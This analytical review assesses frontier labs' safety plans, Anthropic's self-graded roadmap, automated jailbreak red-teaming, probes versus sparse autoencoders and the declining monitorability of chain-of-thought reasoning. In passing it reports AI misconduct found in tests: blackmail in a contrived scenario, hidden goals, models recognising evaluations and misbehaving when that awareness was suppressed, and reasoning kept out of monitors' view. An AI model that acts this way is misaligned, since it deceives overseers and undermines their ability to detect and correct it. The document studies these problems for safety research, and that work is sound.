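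Shah and Farquhar attribute the change to what they expect from the next few generations of models. They think current models probably resemble the AI that will first speed up AI research substantially, so methods that work now have a good chance of working then. Developers' choices today may also shape later models, including how readable their reasoning is. And if progress is very fast, a Gemini model from the near future may drive AI research, so aligning that model would be important.

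This is less of a break with the 2025 plan than it sounds, because Google DeepMind already thought then that powerful AI was plausible by 2030 and preferred methods it could add quickly to existing training. OpenAI moved in a similar direction when it decided to learn from each released system instead of planning backwards from a hypothetical final one.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-related traits seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. Reinforcement learning seemed to matter less, which surprised the researchers. In a follow-up post, Google DeepMind found that removing bad examples from the fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. Training on good examples worked better. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash first on documents describing the traits it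 was supposed to have, then on artificial conversations in which it showed them. The conversations instilled the traits robustly, even in situations unlike those in training.

These posts partly address the question, raised in the plan under robust training, of which data a developer needs to produce an aligned model. They do so by studying what current training does to Gemini, whereas the plan emphasised searching for rare and dangerous failures.

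The best argument against the new direction comes from the team's own earlier work. Farquhar and colleagues argued in the MONA paper that researchers should explore methods for far more capable AI before anyone needs them, because monitoring will probably stop being enough. Methods that work on Gemini today could fail on a model that can deceive its overseers, and by then it may be too late to start on an alternative. Google DeepMind warns that its finding about fine-tuning may not hold for future versions of Gemini.

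Product work may also crowd out safety research. One of the studies of fine-tuning data examined both blackmail in a contrived test and Gemini's confusion about dates. Blackmail is obviously connected to misalignment, while confusion about dates is mainly a product defect, although it may be convenient for studying how training works. A team that measures its success by what gets into Gemini will find it easier to justify studying product defects than misalignment.

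The change seems reasonable if the team is still working seriously on methods for superhuman AI. Its work on debate suggests that it is, though it's hard to tell how serious the effort is. In 2024, the team reported that it had grown by 39% the previous year and by another 37% so far that year. The 2026 summary doesn't include growth figures or the number of people working on each area. The team could test its main assumption more directly by taking a method that instils a trait in one generation of Gemini, applying it unchanged to the next, and publishing the result even if the method fails.

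## Anthropic's research portfolio and its self-graded goals

Anthropic says it has met six of the seven roadmap goals it has closed since February 2026. The seventh was the only goal in the roadmap's alignment category, and Anthropic retired it in October without setting another. Readers can therefore check the company's security and policy goals more easily than anything OpenAI or Google DeepMind promised, but they have little to check on alignment research.

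### The 2023 portfolio

Anthropic published its first broad research plan, *Core Views on AI Safety*, in March 2023. The plan gave two reasons to worry about advanced AI. A system much more competent than its overseers could pursue the wrong goals without them noticing, as a chess novice can't spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Rapid progress could also upset economies and the balance of power, which would make careful work harder. Nobody knew how difficult alignment would be, so Anthropic spread its research over six areas.

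| Area announced in 2023 | What followed | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability | A dedicated team, whose methods now help assess new models | Expanded |
| Scalable oversight | Work by the alignment team, including the group Leike joined in 2024 | Carried out |
| Process-oriented learning (rewarding how a model works, not what it achieves) | No team of its own | Cannot be checked |
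| Understanding generalization | A 2023 method for tracing a model's answers to its training examples | Carried out |
| Testing for dangerous failure modes | Deliberately misaligned models, and alignment assessments of new models | Expanded |
| Societal impacts and evaluations | A dedicated team | Carried out |

Anthropic's *Research* page from May 2026 lists separate teams for interpretability, alignment and societal impacts. The alignment team was still publishing in October, when it reported unintended actions by Claude during tests and internal use, according to Anthropic's *Alignment* page. Process-oriented learning, which resembles Google DeepMind's MONA, is the exception, but Anthropic could be using it in ordinary training without anyone outside knowing.

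Anthropic's record here is good, but its plan was easy to carry out. Anthropic named fields of research rather than experiments, and it was already working in several of them, so a few papers in each would have been enough to fulfil the plan.

The plan also said that Anthropic would "sound the alarm" if alignment proved close to impossible. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical forum post, objects that Anthropic never explained how it would decide to stop building larger models. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress. But Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that safety work needs time to keep up with capabilities, not that it can't succeed. Anthropic had not stated what would trigger the alarm, so outsiders can't tell whether this was the one it promised.

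### How the roadmap works

Anthropic introduced its Frontier Safety Roadmap with the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). It wanted the goals to be "ambitious, yet achievable" and hoped that publishing them would act as a "forcing function", or pressure on departments to cooperate on work they might otherwise put off. When Anthropic completes a goal or changes it meaningfully, it archives the old version, usually with the target date and often with its level of confidence that it would succeed.

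Anthropic could rewrite a goal without logging the change, but a copy of the page from May 5, 2026 allows a partial check against the October version. The main descriptions of the three goals that were open on both dates are identical. The first deadline for the experimental security projects changed from September 15 to September 30. In July, Anthropic logged the difference as a typing error, which is credible because the log entry from May 5 already said September 30.

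### The seven closed goals

Anthropic was the only judge of whether it had met these goals.

| Goal as first worded | Target | Confidence stated in advance | Anthropic's verdict | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select and begin one to three "moonshot" security projects | April 1, 2026 | High | Completed, logged April 2 | Carried out |
| Write "a comprehensive internal report" on data retention | April 1, 2026 | High | Completed March 29 | Carried out |
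| Share "a set of ambitious policy proposals" | July 1, 2026 | Not stated | Fulfilled, logged July 8 | Carried out |
| Explore a mock research environment under extreme security | First phase May 15, later September 30, 2026 | Not stated | "Broadly achieved" | Partly carried out |
| Build a prototype of "provable inference" | September 30, 2026 | Not stated | "Broadly achieved" in full | Carried out |
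| Keep Claude's training and behaviour in line with its Constitution | October 1, 2026 | Moderate, or high for some parts | Retired October 19 | Partly carried out |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as all bug bounty participants | January 1, 2027 | Moderate | Completed October 6 | Carried out |

The first two goals were easy to meet. Anthropic had to start at least one security project, from an open-ended list, and write a report for its own leadership. In the summary of the data retention goal, it also said it would set new goals based on the report, but the detailed terms let it announce instead that it would not. It did so in May, saying that "other internal processes" would create enough pressure to get the work done. This leaves the public with no goal to check, though it is a sensible way to run a company.

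Whether Anthropic met its policy goal depends more on interpretation. Anthropic wanted proposals for managing AI risks globally, with requirements that would grow with the risk until they resembled the regulation of nuclear energy or finance. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) instead focuses on what governments should do "in the near term", such as requiring tests for catastrophic risks and investing in defences against biological and cyber attacks. The framework still counts as a set of policy proposals, and its June date suggests Anthropic met the deadline even though it logged the goal a week late. By October, though, Anthropic thought policymakers might also have to address the pace of AI development, which the framework did not target.

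Anthropic postponed one deadline, for the first phase of the mock research environment, by four and a half months. It said the staff were working instead on a broader security programme that would do more good. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, but in October it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". The delay may have been useful if the work changed the company's mind, but the log doesn't include a reason for the change.

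Provable inference means signing a model's output so that anyone can check which weights produced it. This would help reveal whether an attacker had secretly replaced or altered the model. Anthropic's prototype runs on production systems and checks outputs against particular weights. While building it, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic and caught one harmless glitch. It now prefers the name "inference verification" because there are several ways to get high assurance. The prototype fairly counts as carried out, although the new name leaves some doubt about how much the system proves.

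### The retired alignment goal

Under its Constitution goal, Anthropic promised to keep the public Constitution up to date and to check a sample of its training data against it. It also promised to regularly assess Claude's behaviour, using interpretability among other methods, and to search thoroughly for flaws in its own arguments that Claude was aligned.

In July Anthropic changed the wording of the first part. It had promised to update the public document within 90 days of "relevant internal updates", but now the 90 days began when it deployed a model trained on the new text. If the company revised the Constitution on January 1 and first deployed a model trained on it on June 1, the public version would have been due on April 1 under the February wording and on August 30 under the July wording. Anthropic called the change a clarification. There is a case for the later date, since a draft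 that shapes no deployed model affects few people, but the change does give the company more time.

By October, Anthropic had kept the Constitution public and used interpretability evidence in all its recent system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. It had stopped the routine data check after finding nothing new. It had also tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models, but Anthropic acknowledged that it did so "not as extensively as we had intended". The whole goal therefore counts as "partly carried out".

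Anthropic had been highly confident about the parts of the assessments that did not use interpretability, including the testing of its alignment arguments, where it fell short. It was only moderately confident about the interpretability parts, which it delivered. One case is little evidence of how well the company predicts its own work, but it does show that a "high confidence" goal can be missed.

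Anthropic says it retired the goal so that it could consider which goals are most effective for alignment. It plans to keep updating the Constitution and has promised to publish more of its thinking, but these plans do not yet replace the goal.

### The red-teaming goal from start to finish

Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen conversations, to stop people from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. In February, it had a bug bounty with hundreds of participants, an incomplete substitute for a well-funded attacker. To judge whether its own method of red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) was at least as good, Anthropic planned to report whether the method's findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the participants'. It had a technical path in mind but warned that research progress was hard to predict.

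Anthropic compared its automated system with human submissions to bounties that ran from April 20 to September 11, 2026. It gave the system the same eight questions and tested it on the same three generations of classifiers, which made 24 pairings. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairings and tied it in one. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

Comparing the system with the best submission each time is a demanding test, because it combines the strongest work of all the participants. The 24 results aren't independent, since the same trick may work on several generations of a classifier, but luck is still an unlikely explanation. If the three generations are counted as a single test, the system won on all eight questions. A system only as good as the best human would have an even chance on each question, and a 1 in 256 chance of winning all eight.

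The weaker points are coverage and scoring. Anthropic's goal also mentioned chemical weapons, while these bounties tested only biological classifiers. The company measured success against its bounty findings, so the narrower test is defensible, but the result doesn't show that the method works as well for chemistry. Anthropic also hasn't explained how it decided which of two jailbreaks was better. It plans a longer post, and an outside expert with access to the submissions could repeat the scoring.

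The goal counts as "carried out", and Anthropic met it nearly three months early. This is the best evidence in the roadmap that Anthropic can meet a research goal that might have failed. But it is evidence of an output rather than of improved safety, because finding more jailbreaks makes Claude safer only if the company then fixes them.

### The five open goals

All five open goals are "not yet due", and four have deadlines by mid-January 2027.

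| Goal | Target | Change since it was set |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a policy proposal on outside evaluators who work inside AI companies | December 15, 2026 | None, added in October |
| Investigate attacks with "minimal or no human involvement" | January 1, 2027 | None logged |
| Reach an "eyes on everything" state for internal AI development | January 1, 2027 | None logged |
| Publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development, or explain why not | January 15, 2027 | None, added in October |
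| Achieve "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements | July 1, 2027 | Two areas added in October |

The two goals due on January 1 will be more informative than most of those already closed, because both would be hard to complete just by writing a document. For "eyes on everything", Anthropic has to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for threats, including misconduct by staff or by other AI. For the automated investigations, Anthropic has to detect patterns of misuse across many users, starting with possible cyber attacks on some of its products.

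The policy goals are less demanding. By November, Amodei (2026) had proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, so Anthropic has much of the material for the January framework.

The security goal may be the hardest to grade. "A strong majority" could mean 60% of the improvements or 90%, and some improvements may be much harder than others. In October Anthropic added the physical security of datacentres and the security of its computing platform to the programme, as it began to build more of its own infrastructure. The July 2027 percentage will therefore cover a different list from the one Anthropic had in February.

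Five of the twelve goals count as "carried out", two as "partly carried out" and five as "not yet due". Anthropic moved one deadline and changed the wording or scope of three goals. It has not dropped any goal without explanation.

### The commitments that version 3 replaced

The roadmap was part of a larger and more controversial change. Under earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic had committed to safeguards that would keep the risk from its models acceptably low, whatever other developers did. If it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time, it would have to delay or pause. In version 3.0, it kept the plans it expected to achieve alone and turned the more demanding measures into recommendations for the whole industry. It promised to follow those recommendations only if it could be confident that other relevant developers were doing the same.

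Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". Williams and Freund describe a second argument, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, because doing so would have had serious consequences for the company.

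Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had pushed for the change for about a year. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he argues that the old commitments were never as binding as they looked, because Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said that it might do so if competitors did not make similar promises. He accepts that people could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

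Some readers thought that impression was correct. In the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post, one commenter quoted the words "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development" from an earlier explanation of such policies, and thought it would be odd to read in an unspoken exception for when competitors refuse to delay. But the same explanation also warned that voluntary commitments might be too hard to enforce across the industry, so a careful reader had some notice.

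Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, is harsher. His *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* concludes that the company now has "almost no meaningful commitments" on releasing models. Anthropic has to make a good argument that a model is safe, but "they decide what is a good argument". He notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the promises he later helped to replace. Mowshowitz found some good details in the roadmap but nothing likely to constrain the company much. He gives more weight to the periodic Risk Reports and to the requirement that senior executives, the board and Anthropic's trustees approve large advances in capability.

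The argument was still going in October 2026, when the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin included version 3 in a list of complaints about Anthropic. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Amodei also listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including strict biological filters and a delay to its Mythos model. These are good evidence that the company will make some sacrifices, but they don't address the narrower complaint that it gave up a promise about a particular sacrifice before it had to make it.

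The pause commitment counts as "replaced", since Anthropic gave a reason and named a replacement. Anthropic's argument about incentives is strong, but version 3 only partly solves the problem, because Anthropic still defines the capability thresholds. In February, one threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" certain groups make new biological or chemical weapons. By July, Anthropic had changed this to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports Anthropic's view that its models may give relevant groups significant help but don't meet the new threshold.

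In the roadmap, Anthropic says it will extend its protections to more uses of Claude once models reach that level. In October, the page still had the "significantly help" wording from February. A reader could reasonably conclude from the roadmap that the extra protections were already due, but would conclude from the current policy that they weren't.

Anthropic has also redefined automated research, the point by which it expects to have met most of its roadmap goals. In February, its working test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. The July test is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if progress has doubled for reasons that probably include automated research. The new test is more specific in some ways, but outsiders would find it hard to track a deadline tied to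 it.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post written before version 3, predicted that companies would probably abandon their plans for strong security because of the cost. This was partly right for Anthropic, which made protection against the most capable states a recommendation to the industry but kept its own security goals and added to them.

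### Solved problems in the Public Benefit Report

In October 2026, the same month it retired its alignment goal, Anthropic published a much broader self-assessment, the *Public Benefit Report* (2026). The report is due every year and covers the company's progress towards its charter. The first of its five "pillars" is "The technical problems of AI safety are solved."

This pillar is part of Anthropic's definition of success, though it sounds like an announcement when read alone. Anthropic explains it as a state in which people can develop and deploy powerful AI "without severe, irreversible harms". The goal resembles OpenAI's promise to solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment, except that Anthropic has set no date.

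The company's other documents don't support a claim that it has reached this state. In the roadmap, it calls the risk of catastrophic sabotage by today's models "very low (though not negligible)". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their abilities or tendencies could change suddenly as they grow. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub, told colleagues in a 2025 memo that he considered most current models fairly well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. The public version of the memo, evhub (2025), *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, is hard to reconcile with a solution within a year.

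The report and the roadmap would be more useful together if Anthropic set a new alignment goal that could show progress on the first pillar. The red-teaming goal is a good template. Anthropic could ask one team to train misaligned models in secret and commit to having a second team catch a stated share of them by a stated date. Amodei's target for interpretability by 2027 could serve a similar purpose, but it is not on the roadmap.

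### Who could check the grades

Employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust see the unredacted roadmap. The Trust is a body of trustees that can appoint some of Anthropic's directors. These groups have no formal role in the grading, and they are less likely to object to a generous claim, such as "broadly achieved", than to a false one.

Redacting security goals is reasonable, because details of a company's defences help attackers. But these are also the goals whose completion is hardest for outsiders to check. If Anthropic reports in July 2027 that it made a strong majority of its planned security improvements, the public may not be able to tell whether those included the most important ones.

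A company that picks its own goals, and wants them to be achievable, should meet most of them, so Anthropic's five out of seven is weaker evidence than it would be if an outsider had chosen the goals. The two trivial goals from the spring weaken it further. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' safety policies, concludes that such documents may work better for improving a company's own risk management than for holding it to account. Anthropic's talk of forcing functions is consistent with that conclusion.

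Outsiders could review the roadmap without its secrets being published. The nonprofit METR reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The Trust can now request an external review of a Risk Report, but it had not done so for the August one, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

In September, Amodei announced that outside evaluators would get permanent access to Anthropic's safety practices (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). If their remit included the roadmap, they could rescore the 24 red-teaming comparisons, read the list of security improvements and decide what "a strong majority" means before July 2027.

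## Two research bets that changed size: sparse autoencoders and reading models' reasoning

Google DeepMind cut back its research on sparse autoencoders in March 2025, after its own tests showed that a far simpler tool did better. It gave good public evidence for the change. At about the same time, chain-of-thought monitoring, which involves reading models' written reasoning, became a bigger priority. But by late 2026, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, were finding that this reasoning had become a less dependable guide to what models do. No company has yet shown that it has an equally good replacement for chain-of-thought monitoring.

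### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a language model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A single number rarely matches anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as a sum of a few entries from a much larger dictionary, which can have more than 100,000 entries.

Each entry is a feature, which has a fixed direction (a list of numbers) and a strength, which is zero when the feature is inactive. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by looking at the text that activates it most. Google DeepMind's researchers found one feature that seemed to respond to question marks.

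Training builds the dictionary by keeping this loss as low as possible:

loss = reconstruction error + λ × sparsity penalty

The reconstruction error measures how far the sum of the active features is from the original activations. The sparsity penalty rises with the number of active features, and the researchers choose λ to set how much each extra feature adds to the total. Suppose one description of some activations uses 10 features and has an error of 4, while another uses 60 features and has an error of 1. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 5 and 7, so training favours the description with 10 features. If λ is 0.05, the totals are 4.5 and 4, so training favours the one with 60.

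So the features depend partly on a setting that researchers choose. Neither term measures whether a person can understand the features or do anything useful with them.

Much early research tried to improve the trade-off between the two terms. A common penalty adds up the strengths of the active features, so training can lower the loss by underestimating the strength of every feature. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues designed a version with a better trade-off, described in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*.

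### Google DeepMind's negative results

In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to study their basic science. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported on whether sparse autoencoders helped with a task that is useful in its own right, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, some of which included jailbreaks.

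The researchers compared the autoencoder with a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. They expected the probe to do well on prompts like its training examples but thought the autoencoder might do better on unfamiliar ones. A detector that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples.

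The team used activations from Gemma 2 9B, a small model whose weights Google has published. The team trained on 4,046 prompts, validated on 1,014 and tested on 3,850 from different sources, including jailbreaks absent from the training set. Some harmful-looking prompts were made innocuous, for example by asking only for synonyms of the key words, so a detector could not succeed just by noticing alarming words.

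The linear probe's score is how often it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A perfect detector scores 1.0, and guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One autoencoder feature | Did not fit even the training data | Below the linear probe |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Nearly perfect | Clearly below the linear probe |
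| Linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction | Less than 0.003 below the first probe | 0.048 below the first probe |

Extra training on chat conversations improved the autoencoders but closed only about half the gap. The last row helps to explain the failure. The first probe showed that the model's activations contained the information, so the autoencoder must have lost some of it while reconstructing them. Smith and colleagues also suggest that harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder might capture it poorly.

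The autoencoder was useful in one way, by revealing that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. A detector could therefore have learned to classify every question as safe. The researchers fixed this flaw before the comparison, but the fix also helped the linear probe, so the test was slightly unfair to the autoencoder.

### The decision to change direction

Smith and colleagues did not think this experiment alone justified a change of direction, but other studies had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods did better than autoencoder probes on average across many datasets, and that they could also find flaws in data. The two studies are not fully independent, because two Google DeepMind researchers co-wrote both. Other groups had disappointing results when they used autoencoders to steer models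 or make them forget information.

Anthropic researchers had found that autoencoders were slightly better than probes at detecting biological misuse. Smith and colleagues thought this came from how the detector combined evidence across a prompt, and guessed that a better probe would do as well. Even if they were wrong, a slight advantage on one task is far less than researchers had hoped for from so much work.

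Researchers have long been unable to check how many of a real model's features an autoencoder has found, because nobody knows what the "true" features are. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by using artificial data whose features they knew. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Real models may behave differently, but the result supports the decision Google DeepMind had made almost a year earlier.

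The team announced that it was making basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. It planned instead to explore models deliberately trained to deceive, models that reason before answering, and model diffing, which looks for changes between two versions of a model. It kept autoencoders as a tool and said it might return to researching them if someone made real progress on their flaws.

### The "pragmatic" approach

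At the end of November 2025, the team explained its new approach in more detail in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which rejects complete reverse-engineering of a model as the main aim. The team recommends that researchers instead choose a problem that matters for safety, find a task on today's models that measures progress on it, and try the simplest method first. In a talk given around the same time, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), team leader Neel Nanda described this as work that researchers could test on current models.

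The team also admitted "significant tactical errors". It had spent much of 2024 on autoencoders, judging them by reconstruction error and sparsity, and later found it hard to say what an improvement in either meant. It thought it would have learned faster from practical tests. The team changed its plan promptly once it had the evidence, but it could have collected that evidence earlier.

After the 2025 comparison, Google DeepMind developed new kinds of probe for practical use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyber attacks. Four of the researchers who reported the negative results also co-wrote this paper. A probe reads activations that the model has already produced, so it needs little extra computation. The best probes performed about as well as a detector built from a full language model,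 at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

A system combining the probe and the language model uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low, and runs the language model only on cases in between. In one comparison, the combined system ran the language model on about 8% of prompts and made fewer errors than either detector alone, although the margin was uncertain. Google has put probes informed by this work into the public version of Gemini.

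Kramár and colleagues designed new probes because earlier ones did badly on long prompts. They acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to them. Such attackers are a problem for misuse detectors in general.

Researchers hoped autoencoders would show them things they hadn't thought to look for, whereas a probe can find only what somebody has labelled. This matters for misalignment because nobody has a large set of confirmed examples from a model that is secretly pursuing its own goals. Google DeepMind still considers autoencoders powerful for this kind of discovery, and it later included them in Gemma Scope 2, a set of interpretability tools for its Gemma 3 models.

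One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton, for example, could hardly have predicted what mechanics would do for the world. This is a fair objection to making every researcher follow the new approach, but it is less persuasive as a defence of autoencoders, because their supporters had predicted practical benefits that mostly failed to appear.

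### The same tool at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic did more than any other company to popularise sparse autoencoders, and in 2024 both Anthropic and OpenAI trained them on some of their largest models. Neither seems to have announced a retreat like Google DeepMind's. Both later used autoencoders mainly to investigate particular models, a use Google DeepMind also recommends.

In one Anthropic experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked colleagues who did not know the goal to find it. Google DeepMind counts extracting such goals among the successes of sparse autoencoders. OpenAI's 2025 study, described earlier, looked at models that became broadly misaligned after training on bad examples in a narrow area, and used an autoencoder to find the features that distinguished those models.

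Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 are a good example of a simpler method working better. On the company's existing alignment tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. Google DeepMind attributes this to the model having become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's interpretability researchers found a direction in the model's activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it, and the model then misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. The true rate could be higher, because the method only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested.

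The best version of this method used a direction calculated from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it after years of research. Anthropic's interpretability research still helped with a real decision about a frontier model, so a company can reasonably expand its interpretability work while relying less on autoencoders.

### Amodei's goal for 2027

In April 2025, a month after Google DeepMind's negative results, Amodei set Anthropic the much larger goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in AI models by 2027 (Gülen, 2025, *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*). In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he argued that people can't stop AI progress but can influence the order in which things happen, and that interpretability needs to mature before the most powerful systems arrive.

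The goal is "not yet due". Anthropic has less than four weeks left if "by 2027" means before 2027 begins, or almost thirteen months if it means by the end of 2027. Anthropic does not appear to have published a measure of its progress, and the goal is missing from its safety roadmap.

Success is also hard to define. To show that a method detects most problems, a company needs an estimate of how many there are. Researchers can plant problems in a model and count how many a second group finds, but planted problems may be easier to find than natural ones. The Sonnet 4.5 case shows that interpretability can expose a problem in a real model, but not how many others the researchers missed.

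Success looks doubtful, judging by what researchers have said. In July 2025, three months after Amodei's essay, researchers from several organisations, including Anthropic, wrote that interpretability would need further breakthroughs before it became a reliable, practical way to oversee AI agents. Nanda said on the *80,000 Hours* podcast that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead and that he saw no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking.

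Amodei's goal of reliably detecting most problems doesn't strictly require a complete understanding of models. Low-compute probes, steering and autoencoders could together detect many kinds of problem. But Anthropic has not published evidence that it is close to the goal, and it will probably miss it if "reliably" and "most" are taken literally.

### Why hard problems push reasoning into text

The July 2025 paper, by Korbak and colleagues, is mainly about chain-of-thought monitoring. It gives two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to be informative. A model may tend to reason in writing even when the task doesn't require it, and hard enough tasks may require it.

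The second reason follows from the design of the Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all frontier models. To produce each token, a Transformer passes information up through a fixed number of layers. It can send a result from the upper layers back to the lower ones only by writing a token and reading it again. A long chain of steps therefore has to go through the text, much as a person needs paper for a long calculation.

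Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this argument into a measurement. They count the steps in the longest chain of simple operations a model can perform between one readable point and the next. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. For example, adding four numbers takes two steps, because a machine can add two pairs at once and then add the results. Adding 1,024 numbers this way takes ten steps.

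For Google's Gemma 3 models, the upper limit ranges from 4,490 steps in the smallest to 11,662 in the largest. The largest model has 27 times as many parameters but only 2.6 times the depth. Longer inputs hardly help. For the largest model, the limit is

11,322 + 20 × log₂(number of tokens),

so doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps.

Other designs would weaken or remove this constraint. A recurrent network carries hidden information from one token to the next, so its limit grows in proportion to the length of the text. A model could also feed its internal activations back into itself instead of words, which would allow far longer chains of hidden reasoning. A model that kept an unreadable memory would have no limit.

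The measurement is an upper limit, and it counts additions and multiplications, each much smaller than what a person would call a thought. A model could learn to do more within the same number of steps. The argument also shows only that relevant information must appear in the text, not that people can understand it. Korbak and colleagues expect the text to be readable by default because models learn from so much human writing.

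Google DeepMind tested this argument in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. Shah and Farquhar recall that many researchers then dismissed written reasoning as unfaithful, since models often leave out what led to an answer. The team agreed that this happened often, but mainly on easy tasks where the model could have answered without writing out its reasoning. When models needed to write out their reasoning, they had trouble hiding misbehaviour from a monitor. This was good evidence about the models of the time, but a later model might rely less on written reasoning.

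### A shared priority

Korbak and colleagues recommended that frontier developers create good tests of how monitorable a model's reasoning is, publish the results in system cards, and consider those results when deciding whether to train or release a model. For example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning became harder to read during training.

The paper had unusually broad support, with co-authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, AISI and several nonprofits. It represented the co-authors' own views, not necessarily those of their employers. It made chain-of-thought monitoring a shared research priority but did not commit any company to its recommendations.

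OpenAI followed the first recommendation fairly quickly. Its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced a set of tests in December 2025 and reported that monitoring the reasoning could catch far more misbehaviour than watching actions and outputs alone. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* so that others could run the tests. They described the method as an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy.

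Google DeepMind built a tool to measure how readable a model's reasoning is, and used this research in its risk report on Gemini 3 Pro. It also examined the transparency of DiffusionGemma, an experimental model that generates text in a different way. This is close to what Korbak and colleagues wanted developers to do before adopting a new design.

The third recommendation is much harder to check. OpenAI could have considered monitorability carefully before releasing a model and decided that other benefits mattered more. The paper explicitly allows for such trade-offs, so a release alone does not show that a company ignored the recommendation.

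### Less readable reasoning in 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI was still reporting encouraging results. Models were surprisingly bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning when asked to, and more training after the initial phase seemed to make them worse. This suggested that they would also struggle to hide misbehaviour.

By September, OpenAI had a model, GPT-6 Astra, that did worse on the company's own tests. The system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reported that the model's reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than the reasoning of earlier models did. Researchers outside the company were also worried that Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had co-written the 2025 position paper and was now warning against a race toward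 models that can't be monitored.

In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traced the decline to several causes. Models that predict text better can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and some design changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over what it writes. OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

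The finding about reinforcement learning differs from what OpenAI reported in March, which shows how quickly this kind of evidence can go out of date. The finding about prediction is more troubling because developers have always tried to make their models better at predicting text, so a company could lose the ability to read its models' reasoning without doing anything unusual or careless.

AISI, working outside the developers, reached similar findings. In May 2026, its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might deteriorate. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

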